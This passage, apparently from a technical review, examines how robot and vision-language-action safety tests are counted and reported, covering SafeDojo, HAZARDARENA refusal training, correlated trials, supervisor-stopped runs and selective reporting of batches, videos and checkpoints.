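Without a trial count, nobody can calculate a bound on the collision rate. If the team ran AEGIS once in each of the four arrangements, and it avoided collisions at the simulated rate of 68.9%, it would get through all four without a collision 23% of the time. Hu and colleagues describe the hardware performance as "consistent with the results observed in simulation", which is probably fair. But a robot that matched those results would collide in a fifth to a third of its runs, and few people would guess that from a video of successful runs.

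### Training a policy to avoid contact

A filter corrects a policy from outside. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, instead build safety into the VLA's training. The robot earns a reward for progress on the task and incurs a cost for unsafe events. Training then solves a constrained problem:

maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d

Here J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost, and d is a limit that the developer chooses. The constraint applies to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still collide occasionally. *SafeVLA* also deliberately provokes a wide range of unsafe behaviour for the policy to learn from.

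*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar constraint but trains the policy inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would see after each action. One network scores the predicted images for progress, and another estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle. If the average estimated probability exceeds a set limit, training increases the penalty for contact. All the collision examples come from simulation. For the real robot, the team added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

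The hardware test used Franka arms on five tasks, such as putting bread into a toaster and stacking blocks, with a box placed in the robot's path. The team ran each of seven methods ten times per task, for 350 trials in total. A trial counted as a task success if the robot followed the instruction, and as a safe success if it also never touched the box. The team built its own versions of SafeVLA and AEGIS on the same base VLA as SafeDojo, and these versions' results may not reflect what the original systems can do.

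*SafeDojo* reports percentages. Converted into counts, they also show how many trials in total could have involved contact with the box.

| Method | Completed, of 50 | Completed without contact | Contact in completed trials | Possible contacts in all 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 | 3 of 38 (8%) | 3 to 15 |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 to 32 |
| AEGIS | 9 | 8 | 1 of 9 (11%) | 1 to 42 |
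| WoVR | 33 | 11 | 22 of 33 (67%) | 22 to 39 |
| WMPO | 26 | 9 | 17 of 26 (65%) | 17 to 41 |
| PPO | 18 | 7 | 11 of 18 (61%) | 11 to 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (base VLA) | 10 | 5 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 to 45 |

SafeDojo's safe success rate was 70%, compared with 36% for SafeVLA. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.1%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But the safe success rate is the completion rate multiplied by the share of completed trials without contact, which is 76% × 92% for SafeDojo and 40% × 90% for SafeVLA. Nearly all of the difference comes from SafeDojo completing more tasks. Among completed trials, contact occurred in 3 of 38 for SafeDojo and 2 of 20 for SafeVLA, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 100% for that difference.

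The hardware results also leave out contacts in failed trials. SafeDojo failed 12 trials and SafeVLA failed 30, and the robot may have touched the box in any number of them. Some contacts seem likely, since the SafeDojo paper notes that collisions can loosen a grasp or push the target away. Across each policy's 50 trials, the contact rate could be anywhere from 6% to 30% for SafeDojo and from 4% to 64% for SafeVLA. The test therefore can't show which policy touches obstacles less often.

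The simulated results are more informative on this point because they cover collisions in all episodes, including those where the robot didn't finish the task. With obstacles placed near the target, SafeDojo avoided contact in 72.8% of episodes on average over 16 tasks, and SafeVLA in 71.3%. AEGIS did best, at 81.5%, but it completed so few tasks that its safe success rate, 28.5%, was the lowest of all seven methods. Safe success is a reasonable measure for someone who wants a useful robot, but estimating how often the robot will hit things requires the collision rate.

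The comparison with WoVR is better evidence that SafeDojo's safety training works. WoVR also trains a VLA inside a learned video model, but without a safety constraint. WoVR touched the box in 22 of its 33 completed trials, and SafeDojo in 3 of its 38. The p-value for this difference is below one in a million. These counts leave out failed trials. Even if SafeDojo had touched the box in every failed trial and WoVR in none, SafeDojo would still have fewer contacts, 15 against 22, although that difference would not be significant.

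SafeDojo trained a separate policy for each task, while WoVR trained one for each group of simulated tasks. This difference is unlikely to explain the result, because WMPO, another method without a safety constraint, also trained a separate policy for each task and still touched the box in 17 of its 26 completed trials.

These results do not establish a low contact rate for SafeDojo. With 3 contacts in 38 completed trials, the upper bound is 19.2%, and it covers only those trials. The results for single tasks are weaker still. In the five comparisons of safe success between SafeDojo and SafeVLA, each with ten trials per method, the smallest p-value is 14%. The team writes that "the modest trial count warrants cautious interpretation". That caution is right, but more trials would not have supplied the missing contact data.

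The chosen SafeDojo policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the cost budget of 0.2 used in training. This cost comes from the network's own contact estimates inside the video model, and *SafeDojo* states that meeting the budget there does not establish that the policy would meet the constraint on a real robot.

### Training a policy to refuse

A robot can also do harm without hitting anything, for example by handing a knife to a baby. *HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLAs carry out dangerous instructions that they are physically able to follow. It matches each dangerous instruction with safe ones that need the same kind of movement in the same setting. For example, an instruction to push a fork into a power strip might be matched with one to push a harmless object into an ordinary slot.

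The matching helps distinguish refusal from incompetence. If a robot can fill the slot but never puts the fork into the power strip, it has probably learned to treat the two instructions differently.

For the hardware test, Chen and colleagues ran the VLA π0 on a Franka Panda arm. They used an unlit cigarette, an unplugged power strip, and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. The five groups of tasks each had one dangerous instruction and two safe ones. The team ran each instruction 100 times on each of two versions of π0, for a total of 3,000 trials, far more than in most hardware studies.

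One version of π0 learned only from demonstrations of safe tasks. The other also learned from an equal number of automatically generated refusals. In each refusal, the robot receives a dangerous instruction, approaches the work area and then returns to its resting position.

| Task group | Safe tasks completed, before and after refusal training | Hazards completed before, of 100 | Hazards completed after, of 100 | Upper bound after |
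|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% and 83% | 82 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% and 33% | 25 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% and 55% | 33 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Mixing cleaners | 29% and 31% | 17 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% and 35% | 41 | 0 | 3.0% |
| All five | 46.0% and 47.4% | 198 of 500 | 2 of 500 | 1.25% |

Before refusal training, π0 completed dangerous instructions almost as often as safe ones (39.6% versus 46.0% of the time). Chen and colleagues conclude that training on safe tasks alone teaches a robot skills that it will also use for harm. The hardware counts support this well, at least for π0 on these tasks.

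The counts also leave no real doubt that refusal training reduced hazardous completions. Even the smallest fall, from 17 to 1 for mixing cleaners, has a p-value below 0.0001. On average, the robot completed the safe tasks about as often as before, so incompetence can't explain the reduction. Success on the safe tasks did change in some categories, rising by 18 percentage points for cigarettes and falling by 6 or 7 for babies and valuables.

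The remaining rate is less certain. Pooling all five groups gives 2 completions in 500 trials and lowers the bound to 1.25%, but that figure applies to an even mix of the five instructions. If one came up much more often than the others, its own bound would be the relevant one. Each group's 100 trials also repeat a single dangerous instruction, with the objects shifted by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 15 degrees, so they give little indication of how the robot would respond to a new hazard or even a new wording.

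There is some reason to worry about new hazards. In simulation, π0 still completed some dangerous tasks after refusal training, mostly ones whose dangerous and safe versions looked or sounded alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. Chen and colleagues suspect that the policy had partly learned to recognise surface patterns. On hardware, however, the baby task produced no hazardous completions. The real scenes may have been easier to tell apart, or the remaining failures may have been too rare to show up in 100 trials.

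#### Attempts that do not end in harm

Counting only completed hazards can make a clumsy robot look safe. A robot that drops a fork while trying to push it into a socket has not refused the task, and it might succeed next time. In simulation, Chen and colleagues therefore record three stages. An attempt begins when the robot's hand comes within 10 cm of the relevant object. The robot commits when its hand or the object reaches a position where harm is imminent, such as the space just around the socket. Completion means the harm occurs. The stages must happen in this order, so an arm that merely passes near a socket on its way elsewhere does not count as committing.

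Counting commitments instead of completions can reverse a safety ranking. On the simulated outlet task, a VLA called NORA completed the hazard in 34% of episodes and another called VLA-Adapter in 36%, but NORA committed in 62% and VLA-Adapter in only 46%. NORA looks slightly safer by completions because it failed more often at the last step, even though it came close to causing harm more often.

An experimenter watched videos of the hardware trials and sorted them into four outcomes: the robot completed the hazard, began the dangerous movement and stalled, carried out part of the task, or did not engage with it. Chen and colleagues say they treat a low completion rate as evidence of refusal only if the robot also rarely engages with the task or begins the dangerous movement. The four labels could show this, but the hardware results give only completion rates, so readers can't check whether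 the robot met that standard.

The matched safe tasks give a rough estimate of how often the robot could have attempted the dangerous ones. After refusal training, π0 completed the safe version of the mixing task 31% of the time. If it would succeed equally often when it tried to mix dangerous cleaners, the 4.7% upper bound on completions is consistent with attempts in up to 15% of trials. For the baby task, where the robot is much more skilled, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of only 3.6%. Few completions are therefore stronger evidence of refusal when the robot is good at the task.

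The simulated results suggest that the true figures are lower than these limits. In simulation, refusal training cut the rate at which π0 committed to a hazard from 61% to 6%, and the completion rate from 33% to 4%. Greater clumsiness at the last step alone would have lowered the completion rate but left the commitment rate high.

Even so, the hardware test is not clear evidence that caution transferred from simulation, because the paper's account does not specify whether the real robot learned to refuse from simulated examples or from movements generated for the real arm. If it learned from movements generated for the real arm, the test would show that refusal training works on hardware, which is valuable, but not that caution transferred.

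### Reductions and absolute rates

These experiments give stronger evidence of reductions than of low remaining risk, because the unprotected robots were so often unsafe. If Chen and colleagues had run only 20 trials per policy and seen 8 hazardous completions before refusal training and none after, the p-value would have been 0.3%, but the upper bound on the hazardous completion rate after training would still have been 13.9%. A bound below 1% requires 299 clean trials per hazard, and even this study ran only about a third of that number.

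| Hardware comparison | Violations | Support for a reduction | Support for a low absolute rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, with and without refusal training | 2 of 500 against 198 of 500 completed hazards | Strong, for completed hazards | Moderate for these five instructions together (up to 1.25%), weaker for each one (up to 3.0% or 4.7%), unknown for attempts |
| *SafeDojo* against WoVR | 3 of 38 against 22 of 33 completed trials | Strong, for completed trials | Weak: up to 19.2% of completed trials, with contacts in failed trials unreported |
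| Corsi and colleagues, with and without the filter | 0 of 18 against 5 of 18 trials | Moderate, but the size is very uncertain | Weak: up to 15.3% |
| *SafeDojo* against its own version of SafeVLA | 3 of 38 against 2 of 20 completed trials | None for contact, although SafeDojo completed more tasks | Weak, as in the comparison with WoVR |
| Hu and colleagues, with and without AEGIS | No counts published | Description and video only | None |

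## Why repeated trials carry less information than their number suggests

Fifty clean trials put an upper bound of 5.8% on a robot's violation rate if the trials are independent and come from the conditions the claim is about, and if the testers noticed every violation. Robot tests rarely meet all of these requirements. Researchers often run a policy many times in a few scenes, on one robot and within a few days, while somebody stands by to stop the robot.

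### Trials in the same scene

Suppose a robot's laser scanner can't detect glass. The robot may hit a glass table in most trials in one room, but never hit anything in a room without one. After a few trials in either room, more trials there add little information.

Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, r. It is 0 if trials in the same scene are no more alike than trials in different scenes, and 1 if every trial in a scene ends the same way. With m trials in each scene, the uncertainty grows as if the number of trials had been divided by the design effect:

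design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would carry the same information, and it equals the number of trials divided by the design effect. If a robot completes 50 clean trials, ten in each of five scenes, and r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 50 trials then carry as much information as about 13.5 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 5.8% to about 20%.

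| Test, with r = 0.3 | Total trials | Effective trials | Approximate 95% upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scenes, 1 trial each | 50 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 25 scenes, 2 trials each | 50 | 38.5 | 7.5% |
| 10 scenes, 5 trials each | 50 | 22.7 | 12.3% |
| 5 scenes, 10 trials each | 50 | 13.5 | 19.9% |
| 5 scenes, 100 trials each | 500 | 16.3 | 16.8% |

Running ten times as many trials in the same five scenes barely improves the bound. Even with unlimited repeats, five scenes provide no more information than 5/0.3, or about 17, independent trials.

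Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, derive the same limit for success rates. If a robot attempts each task J times in each of K scenes, the variance of its average score is

(σ² + B/J) / K

Here σ² is the variation in difficulty between scenes, and B is the random variation between attempts in one scene. More attempts per scene shrink only B/J, so the variance can't fall below σ²/K unless the testers add scenes.

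Gläßer and colleagues tested two mobile robots, Spot and Stretch, on randomly arranged shelves with doors and drawers. Spot opened 88% of drawers overall, but its rate ranged from 65% to 100% depending on the subset of scenes. Stretch opened 64% overall and 71% in its best subset, so an unlucky choice of scenes could have reversed the ranking.

#### How large the correlation is

Robotics papers rarely report r, but some publish enough data to estimate it. The margins of error that Gläßer and colleagues calculate are about twice as wide as they would be if all trials were independent. The effective sample size was therefore about a quarter of the actual number of trials, which implies that r was roughly 0.15 for drawers and 0.26 for doors.

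Other tests suggest higher correlations. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in all 15 runs from three starting arrangements but in only 3 of 10 from the other two, which implies a correlation above 0.5 between runs from the same arrangement. In Arkhangelskiy's benchmark, each run contains about 4.4 placements of an object, and placement times within a run have a correlation of 0.66 to 0.71. The correlation is weaker for whether a placement finishes by a given time, at about 0.37 based on Arkhangelskiy's fitted design effect of 2.25.

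These estimates make 0.3 a plausible example, but they come from a few scenes or from repeated actions within a run. They also all measure task performance, and violations could be more or less correlated than that. A test with no violations can't be used to estimate their correlation, because r can only be estimated when some trials end differently from others.

The design effect is also only an approximation when a test finds no violations. It describes the variance of an average, whereas the bound after a clean test depends on the chance of seeing no violations at all. For five scenes of ten trials with r = 0.3, that chance depends on how the violation rate varies between scenes. If some scenes are completely safe and the rest are equally dangerous, the bound is 19.8%, almost exactly what the formula gives. If the rate varies smoothly between scenes, following a beta distribution, the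 bound is 13.3%. Both are more than twice the 5.8% bound for independent trials.

Arkhangelskiy accounts for correlation by resampling whole runs to calculate confidence intervals, which avoids treating each placement as independent. This is sensible when results vary, but it fails when a test has no violations, because every resample also has none and the interval for the violation rate contains only zero.

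A tester who doesn't know r can instead count each scene as one trial. Five clean scenes put an upper bound of 45.1% on the probability that a new scene would produce at least one violation in ten trials. This bound is weak, but it requires no guess about r.

#### How papers count their trials

Tests with repeated scenes are common. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) reports 20 runs per method on three of its four tasks, with four runs in each of five task variations. If such a test recorded no violations and r were 0.3, the 20 runs would carry as much information as about 10.5 independent runs, and the upper bound on the violation rate would be 24.8% instead of 13.9%. Spreading the runs evenly over the variations is still better than running all 20 in a single variation.

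Sessions can create the same problem. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026), a session consists of ten trials, five from each of two starting conditions. The paper pools trials across sessions, up to 117 for one grasping skill, and uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which treat the trials as independent. If results differ between sessions, those intervals are too narrow.

*Memory Without Curation* (2026) also treats every run as independent, but its operator resets and randomises the scene before each one. This makes the assumption more reasonable, although resets can't remove the effect of using the same robot or room throughout. Without resets, the dependence is stronger. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robot tasks, each job starts from the state the previous jobs left behind. The paper therefore recommends either analysing whole runs or accounting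 for the dependence between jobs, and warns that the usual statistical corrections can be unreliable when there are few runs.

The robot itself can be the shared factor. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) records 9,834 runs on a fleet of 96 robots. Robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their runs, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. Someone who tested only one of these four robots could have concluded that the fleet usually succeeds or that it usually fails, depending on which robot they tested.

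### Conditions that change over time

A robot's performance can also change when its policy stays the same. *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* (Bose and Kuang, 2021) describes an experiment at Google in which two robots moved identical foam dice from one bin to another. They made about 33,000 attempts over more than five months with the same software and learned model.

Bose and Kuang compared the success rate in earlier periods with the rate in the last two weeks. Since the policy was the same throughout, most of the 95% confidence intervals for the difference should have included zero, but only one did. A researcher who didn't know the policy was unchanged could have concluded that the policy in weeks 13 and 14 was the best and the one in weeks 9 and 10 the worst.

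Bose and Kuang then divided the same attempts into groups at random instead of by date, and the differences disappeared. The cause must have been something that changed over time. They suggest wear, knocks to the robot, lighting and battery charge as possible causes, but don't identify which mattered. They also note that more attempts in each period would only have made the spurious differences look more certain.

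Changes can be much more abrupt. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* reports that one policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before a laboratory was reorganised and in 0 of 8 runs afterwards with the same starting arrangements. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.002, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

If researchers test an old policy on Monday and a new one on Thursday, they can't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the day. They can solve this with random interleaving, which means choosing at random which policy runs next. Dim light or a worn gripper then affects both policies about equally, so the comparison between them remains fair.

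Interleaving doesn't make either policy's measured violation rate more representative of everyday use. Suppose a robot commits a violation in 1% of trials on most days, but in 20% on the one day in ten when low sunlight shines into its camera. Its average violation rate is 2.9%. If testers run 50 trials on a single randomly chosen day, they have a 54% chance of seeing no violations. If they run one trial on each of 50 randomly chosen days, the chance falls to 23%. To support a claim about everyday use, testers need to spread their trials over many days, even if they are testing only one policy.

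### Conditions the test never includes

Repeated trials in one layout show how reliably the robot behaves there, but not how safe it would be in other homes, where the furniture, lighting and people differ.

Suppose one home in ten has a glass table that the robot can't detect. If testers run 50 trials in one randomly chosen home, there is a 90% chance it has no such table, in which case no number of repeats would reveal the problem. They would need to visit 29 randomly chosen homes to have a 95% chance of including at least one with a glass table. A correction for correlated trials can't replace these visits, because it assumes the testers drew their scenes from the range of homes they want to describe.

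Larger benchmarks have this limitation too. *ArmnetBench v0.1* ran each task on only one test station, and its team says it is unknown whether the results would hold on another. Its operators varied the objects' positions but didn't record them, so nobody can check which parts of the workspace the trials covered.

One remedy is to define the range of conditions first and then sample from it. Snyder and colleagues recommend drawing a new environment for every trial when the possible environments vary widely. Gläßer and colleagues use a program that generates random shelf layouts, each with a code that lets another laboratory rebuild it. Because the testers draw layouts at evaluation time, developers can't tune a robot to a known set. The results still apply only to layouts the program can generate, which all use one model of IKEA shelf with various doors, drawers and objects. A record without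 failures on these shelves would be poor evidence that the robot is safe in a kitchen with a toddler.

### Violations that nobody records

Even with well-chosen scenes, testers can miss violations. The operator may not see a light brush against a cup from where they stand, and the arm may hide contact from a camera. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, evaluators record on a form after each run whether the robot collided with anything, so the counts depend on what they could see. For a pancake-flipping task, they recorded no collisions in 18 runs of one policy, two in 17 of another and none in 23 of a third.

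Sensors can detect some of what people miss. In another task from the same paper, a robot pushes a bowl, and a sensor on its hand reads about 20 without contact and more than 500 with it, so software can check the whole run for contact at a forbidden height. But the hand sensor can't detect a collision at the elbow, so testers may still need cameras or other sensors for the rest of the arm.

Some events are also ambiguous. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes three of its authors watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the empty cup and then tip it over on the table. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success. If scorers know which policy has had safety training, they may score ambiguous runs in its favor.

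Hiding the policy's identity helps, but it isn't always possible. Arkhangelskiy hid it from the operator but not from the person who later reviewed the videos, because a policy can be recognised by its movements and grasps. This probably did little harm, since the reviewer only marked when each placement happened and didn't change the number of successes. A reviewer who has to decide whether a robot touched a person's sleeve could more easily be biased, and a safety filter that stops the arm abruptly would be easy to recognise.

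#### Trials that a supervisor stops

Supervisors create a different gap in the data when they stop trials early. Suppose a robot completes 17 of 20 trials without a violation, and the supervisor stops the other three because the arm is moving towards a bystander.

| How testers count the three stopped trials | Violations | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 of 20 | 13.9% |
| Missing | 0 of 17 | 16.2% |
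| Unsafe | 3 of 20 | 34.4% |

Counting the stopped trials as safe gives a bound for the robot and the supervisor together. That may be the right figure for a factory where somebody always watches the robot, but not for a robot that works alone.

Leaving out the stopped trials is reasonable only if the stops had nothing to do with danger, as with a power cut. The supervisor stopped these three because they looked dangerous, so the 16.2% bound is too optimistic.

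Counting supervisor-stopped trials as unsafe gives the most cautious bound. It may overstate the number of collisions, since some supervisors stop a robot that would have turned away in time, but it also measures how often the robot either commits a violation or needs a person to intervene. For a robot meant to work without supervision, this should be the main figure. Testers can publish the other two figures beside it to show how much the result depends on how stopped trials are counted.

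Stops can also distort a comparison if the supervisor knows which policy lacks safety training and stops it sooner. Counting those stops as unsafe would make the safety training look more effective than it is, and counting them as safe would make it look less effective.

### The Toyota protocol

The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) uses a protocol that addresses many of these problems. It tests whether robots learn a task better if they first train on hundreds of others. The team ran 1,800 real trials with two-armed robots on eight tasks, from turning a mug upright to coring and slicing an apple. Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition.

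Each of the 50 trials started from a different arrangement of the objects. For each arrangement, the team ran every policy once, in random order, and reset the scene after each run. The evaluator didn't know which policy was running. To rebuild an arrangement, the evaluator moved the objects until the live camera image matched a stored picture laid over it. The method was imperfect, especially for tall objects and cluttered scenes, and operators sometimes misplaced an object or left one out.

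This design makes comparisons much fairer because all policies face the same arrangements under similar conditions, so neither an easy scene nor a change in lighting should favour one of them. It also avoids wasting trials by repeating the same arrangement ten times.

Evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each run, and a separate group rechecked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 runs. The two groups disagreed about success in 2.31% of cases and about the individual questions in 6.25%. These rates are low for measuring task success, but they would matter for rare violations. A rate of 2.31% is about one run in 50. If the evaluators missed one violation in an otherwise clean set of 50, the upper bound on the violation rate should have been 9.1% instead of 5.8%.

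The study measured task success and progress, not safety. Operators ended a run if the robot succeeded, got stuck or behaved dangerously, so a safety study could use the same procedure and count the dangerous runs separately. Even if none of 50 trials were dangerous, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous runs would be at least 5.8% for each task and condition. That bound would apply mainly to the robot station and objects tested, because 50 arrangements on one station share the same cameras, lighting and hardware.

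The team tested some policies on other stations and with unfamiliar objects, but it chose changes that were easy to make. It avoided changes that would have caused failures from many starting arrangements, because testing them would show little about which policy is better. That is sensible for comparing policies, but a safety test should include the conditions in which the robot is most likely to fail.

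All 50 trials also test the same trained copy of each policy. The team notes that its uncertainty estimates don't include random variation from training. For a claim that a training method produces safe robots, the 50 trials are effectively one cluster, because training again with a different random seed could produce a policy with a different violation rate. To support that claim, a developer would have to train several copies and test each one.

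## Selective reporting of runs, videos and checkpoints

Even a well-designed test gives a misleading violation rate if researchers report only some of its results. A team chooses which runs to film, which tasks to keep in the paper and which checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) to test. It also decides which runs to exclude as hardware faults, when to stop testing and whether to publish. If any of these choices depends on whether the robot misbehaved, the reported rate will tend to be too low.

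Much of this is ordinary debugging. If a robot knocks over a cup on Monday and its developers change the policy, nobody expects them to count Monday's run against the version they test on Friday. The result is sound as long as they stop changing the policy before the test and then report every trial. Selection becomes dishonest when a team hides runs of the same policy that it knows would change the conclusion. The case is less clear when developers see a violation, adjust a setting and restart the count from zero. The new count is fair if the adjustment worked, but if it made no difference, they have given the same policy a second attempt, perhaps without realising it.

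### The best of several batches

A policy that commits a violation in 10% of trials completes 20 independent trials without one about 12% of the time. If a team runs five such batches and reports only the best, the chance that it has a clean batch to report is

1 − (1 − 0.9^20)^5 = 48%

| True violation rate | One batch of 20 | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 5.6% | 10.9% |
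| 10% | 12.2% | 22.8% | 47.7% | 72.6% |
| 5% | 35.8% | 58.8% | 89.1% | 98.8% |

A paper that presented only the clean batch would give the usual upper bound of 13.9% on the violation rate, which would be invalid. A policy with that violation rate has a 5% chance of a clean result in any one batch, but a 23% chance of at least one clean batch in five. If readers knew only that the best of five batches was clean, the correct bound would be 20.5%.

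The pooled data would be much more useful. If the five batches contained 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 violations, the total would be 10 violations in 100 trials, an observed rate of 10% with an upper bound of 16.4%. The two-sided 95% interval would run from 4.9% to 17.6%, showing that the robot is not very safe, which nobody could learn from the clean batch.

A team can get the same effect without dividing its trials into batches. If it keeps testing until the robot completes 20 trials in a row without a violation, a policy with a 10% violation rate will reach that streak after 72 trials on average, and within 100 trials about 78% of the time. Reporting those last 20 trials as if they were the whole test would be badly misleading. Stopping early is legitimate only if the team designed the test for it and reports all the trials.

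### Demonstrations and videos

Selective reporting is easy with video because a clip can show one run and leave out how many were filmed. If a robot hits something in half of its runs, a team that films five runs has a 97% chance of getting at least one without a collision.

Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an account of human labour in robotics, describes a laboratory team that cheered when its robot completed a task. That moment became one second of the demonstration video, which left out months of failed attempts and the engineers who had guided the robot's movements by hand and arranged the room around its limitations.

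Some public demonstrations have also left viewers unsure who was in control. Tesla showed its Optimus humanoid robots at an event in October 2024, and Quartz reported that some analysts didn't know people were assisting the robots remotely. In December 2025, an Optimus handing out water bottles in Miami raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote in Fortune that several incidents had led some people to question how autonomous the robot is. The fall is a reason to doubt the robot's autonomy, but it doesn't prove that someone was controlling it remotely.

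These cases concern what a robot can do, and none is a safety test. But the same problem would invalidate a safety demonstration, because a person steering a robot by remote control also steers it away from obstacles, so a collision-free run is no evidence about the policy.

IEEE Spectrum advises developers to caption the footage itself with context, such as whether the robot was remotely controlled, because people share and re-edit videos without the accompanying text. A caption could also give the number of attempts, which would have helped viewers of the AEGIS safety filter's hardware test. Hu and colleagues presented that test through a video without trial counts. Nothing suggests that they selected the runs, but viewers can't tell from the video whether they did.

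### Checkpoints and tasks

Training usually produces many checkpoints, and testing each one gives a team more chances of a result with no violations. If 20 checkpoints all had a 10% violation rate and each ran 20 trials, there would be a 93% chance that at least one finished without a violation. The team might sincerely believe it had found the safest checkpoint.

*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on which checkpoint is scored and how many trials it gets. The researchers tested whether simulated robots learn better from a selected part of their demonstrations. They first scored each training run by its best checkpoint, with 50 simulated trials per checkpoint. Keeping only the shortest three quarters of the demonstrations seemed to raise success on one task from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they scored the final checkpoint of the same runs with 200 trials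 each, the gain became a small loss, from 80.5% to 79.5%. A second type of policy showed the same reversal.

Checkpoint selection can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues also changed the number of trials and the evaluation's random seed. Picking the best checkpoint should inflate scores, yet the policy trained on all the demonstrations scored higher at its final checkpoint. Selection could still inflate scores substantially. Xu and colleagues mention that another method, FAKTUAL, reports its maximum score over 20 checkpoints with 50 trials each. If every checkpoint had a true success rate of 75% and the scores were independent, the highest would average about 86%.

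Reporting only the best settings can also overstate how well a physical robot performs. In *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues (2019) repeated an earlier study in which a robot arm learned to reach target points. For each of two learning algorithms, they ran the five best of that study's 30 configurations ten times each. For nine of these ten configurations, the new average was below the single value the earlier study had reported. Such drops are expected after picking the highest of many noisy scores, although differences between the two robot setups may also have contributed.

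A team can avoid the problem by always testing the final checkpoint. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the final policy isn't necessarily the best one from training. That matters to someone who wants the best robot, but it doesn't bias the measured violation rate of the policy tested.

Alternatively, the team can choose the checkpoint using separate data. *RACE* (2026) ranks checkpoints by how closely their predicted actions match recordings of successful runs, so the choice uses no hardware trials. This leaves the later hardware test unbiased, but the ranking may not favour safe policies. It penalises departures from the recorded actions whether or not the robot could recover from them, and recordings of successes may contain few dangerous situations.

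Researchers also choose which benchmarks to report and tune their methods to lead on those, according to Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), who audited five simulated benchmarks in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* As a result, they write, new papers almost always claim the best result on every benchmark they include. On LIBERO, the most used of the five, the published scores were enough to prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of these claims. The other claims may still be true, because an average score often contains too little information to determine whether a lead is significant.

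Jiang and colleagues also tested three policies on new random starting positions from LIBERO's own generator. The scores changed by less than one percentage point, so they didn't depend on the particular positions in the official test. But on CALVIN, another benchmark, the official test had covered only a narrow part of the training range for block positions. Varying the positions within that range cut one policy's average from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks out of five.

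Task choice affects hardware results at least as much. The Toyota team writes in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* that it could easily shift absolute success rates by making tasks harder or easier. It aimed for rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. This is sensible for a comparison, but a developer could also choose tasks that lower a violation rate.

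Suppose a robot runs ten trials on each of five tasks and commits two violations, both while handling a knife. The upper bound on the violation rate from all 50 trials is 12.1%. If the developer drops the knife task after seeing the results, the remaining 40 trials have no violations and appear to give a bound of 7.2%. Describing the paper as a study of four tasks doesn't make that bound valid, because the developer chose those tasks for their clean results.

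### Runs excluded as hardware faults

Robots can fail for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a broken cable or a dead battery, and testers need a way to handle those runs. Lynnerup and colleagues excluded one run of a learning algorithm because it failed for an unknown reason and they assumed it was an outlier. They disclosed the exclusion and published the run's learning curve, so readers can judge the exclusion.

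Excluding one run usually has little effect on a success rate, but it can decide a safety result. Suppose a robot completes 15 of 20 tasks and one of its five failures is a collision. If the testers exclude the collision as a hardware fault, the success rate rises only from 75% to 79%, but the paper can report zero collisions instead of one. The upper bound on the collision rate drops from 21.6% to 14.6%.

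Faults can also cause violations. In a home, for example, a delayed sensor reading could make an arm hit somebody. When Lynnerup and colleagues repeated one training run ten times with the same random seed, the last three runs diverged from the first seven, and they suspected a physical problem such as delayed sensor readings. The robot also stopped after every four runs because its control software lost a connection, for reasons they never found.

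Testers should therefore ask whether the same fault could happen in normal use. If it could, the run should count toward the robot's violation rate, even if the policy didn't cause it. They can also publish a separate rate for the policy alone.

The way testers look for faults can introduce bias too. They have good reason to search the logs for a loose connector or a late camera image after a collision, but they probably won't look after a clean run. If a policy has a 5% violation rate and the testers blame half of its violations on hardware, the chance of recording no violations in 20 trials rises from 36% to 60%. A fair exclusion rule applies to every run in the same way. It might exclude all runs in which the controller log shows a lost connection, whether or not the robot touched anything.

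### Unpublished studies and unknown prevalence

Selection can happen between studies as well as within them. Suppose 100 laboratories each test a policy with a 10% violation rate in 20 trials, and only those that see no violations publish. About 12 would publish, and a reader who pooled their results would count 240 trials without a violation and calculate an upper bound of 1.2%, although the true rate is 10%. Adding more studies selected this way would push the bound further below the true rate and make readers more confident in it.

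Nobody appears to have measured how often selective reporting happens in robot safety research. Existing audits mostly concern task success, and they cover only published work, so they can't show how many runs or studies went unreported.

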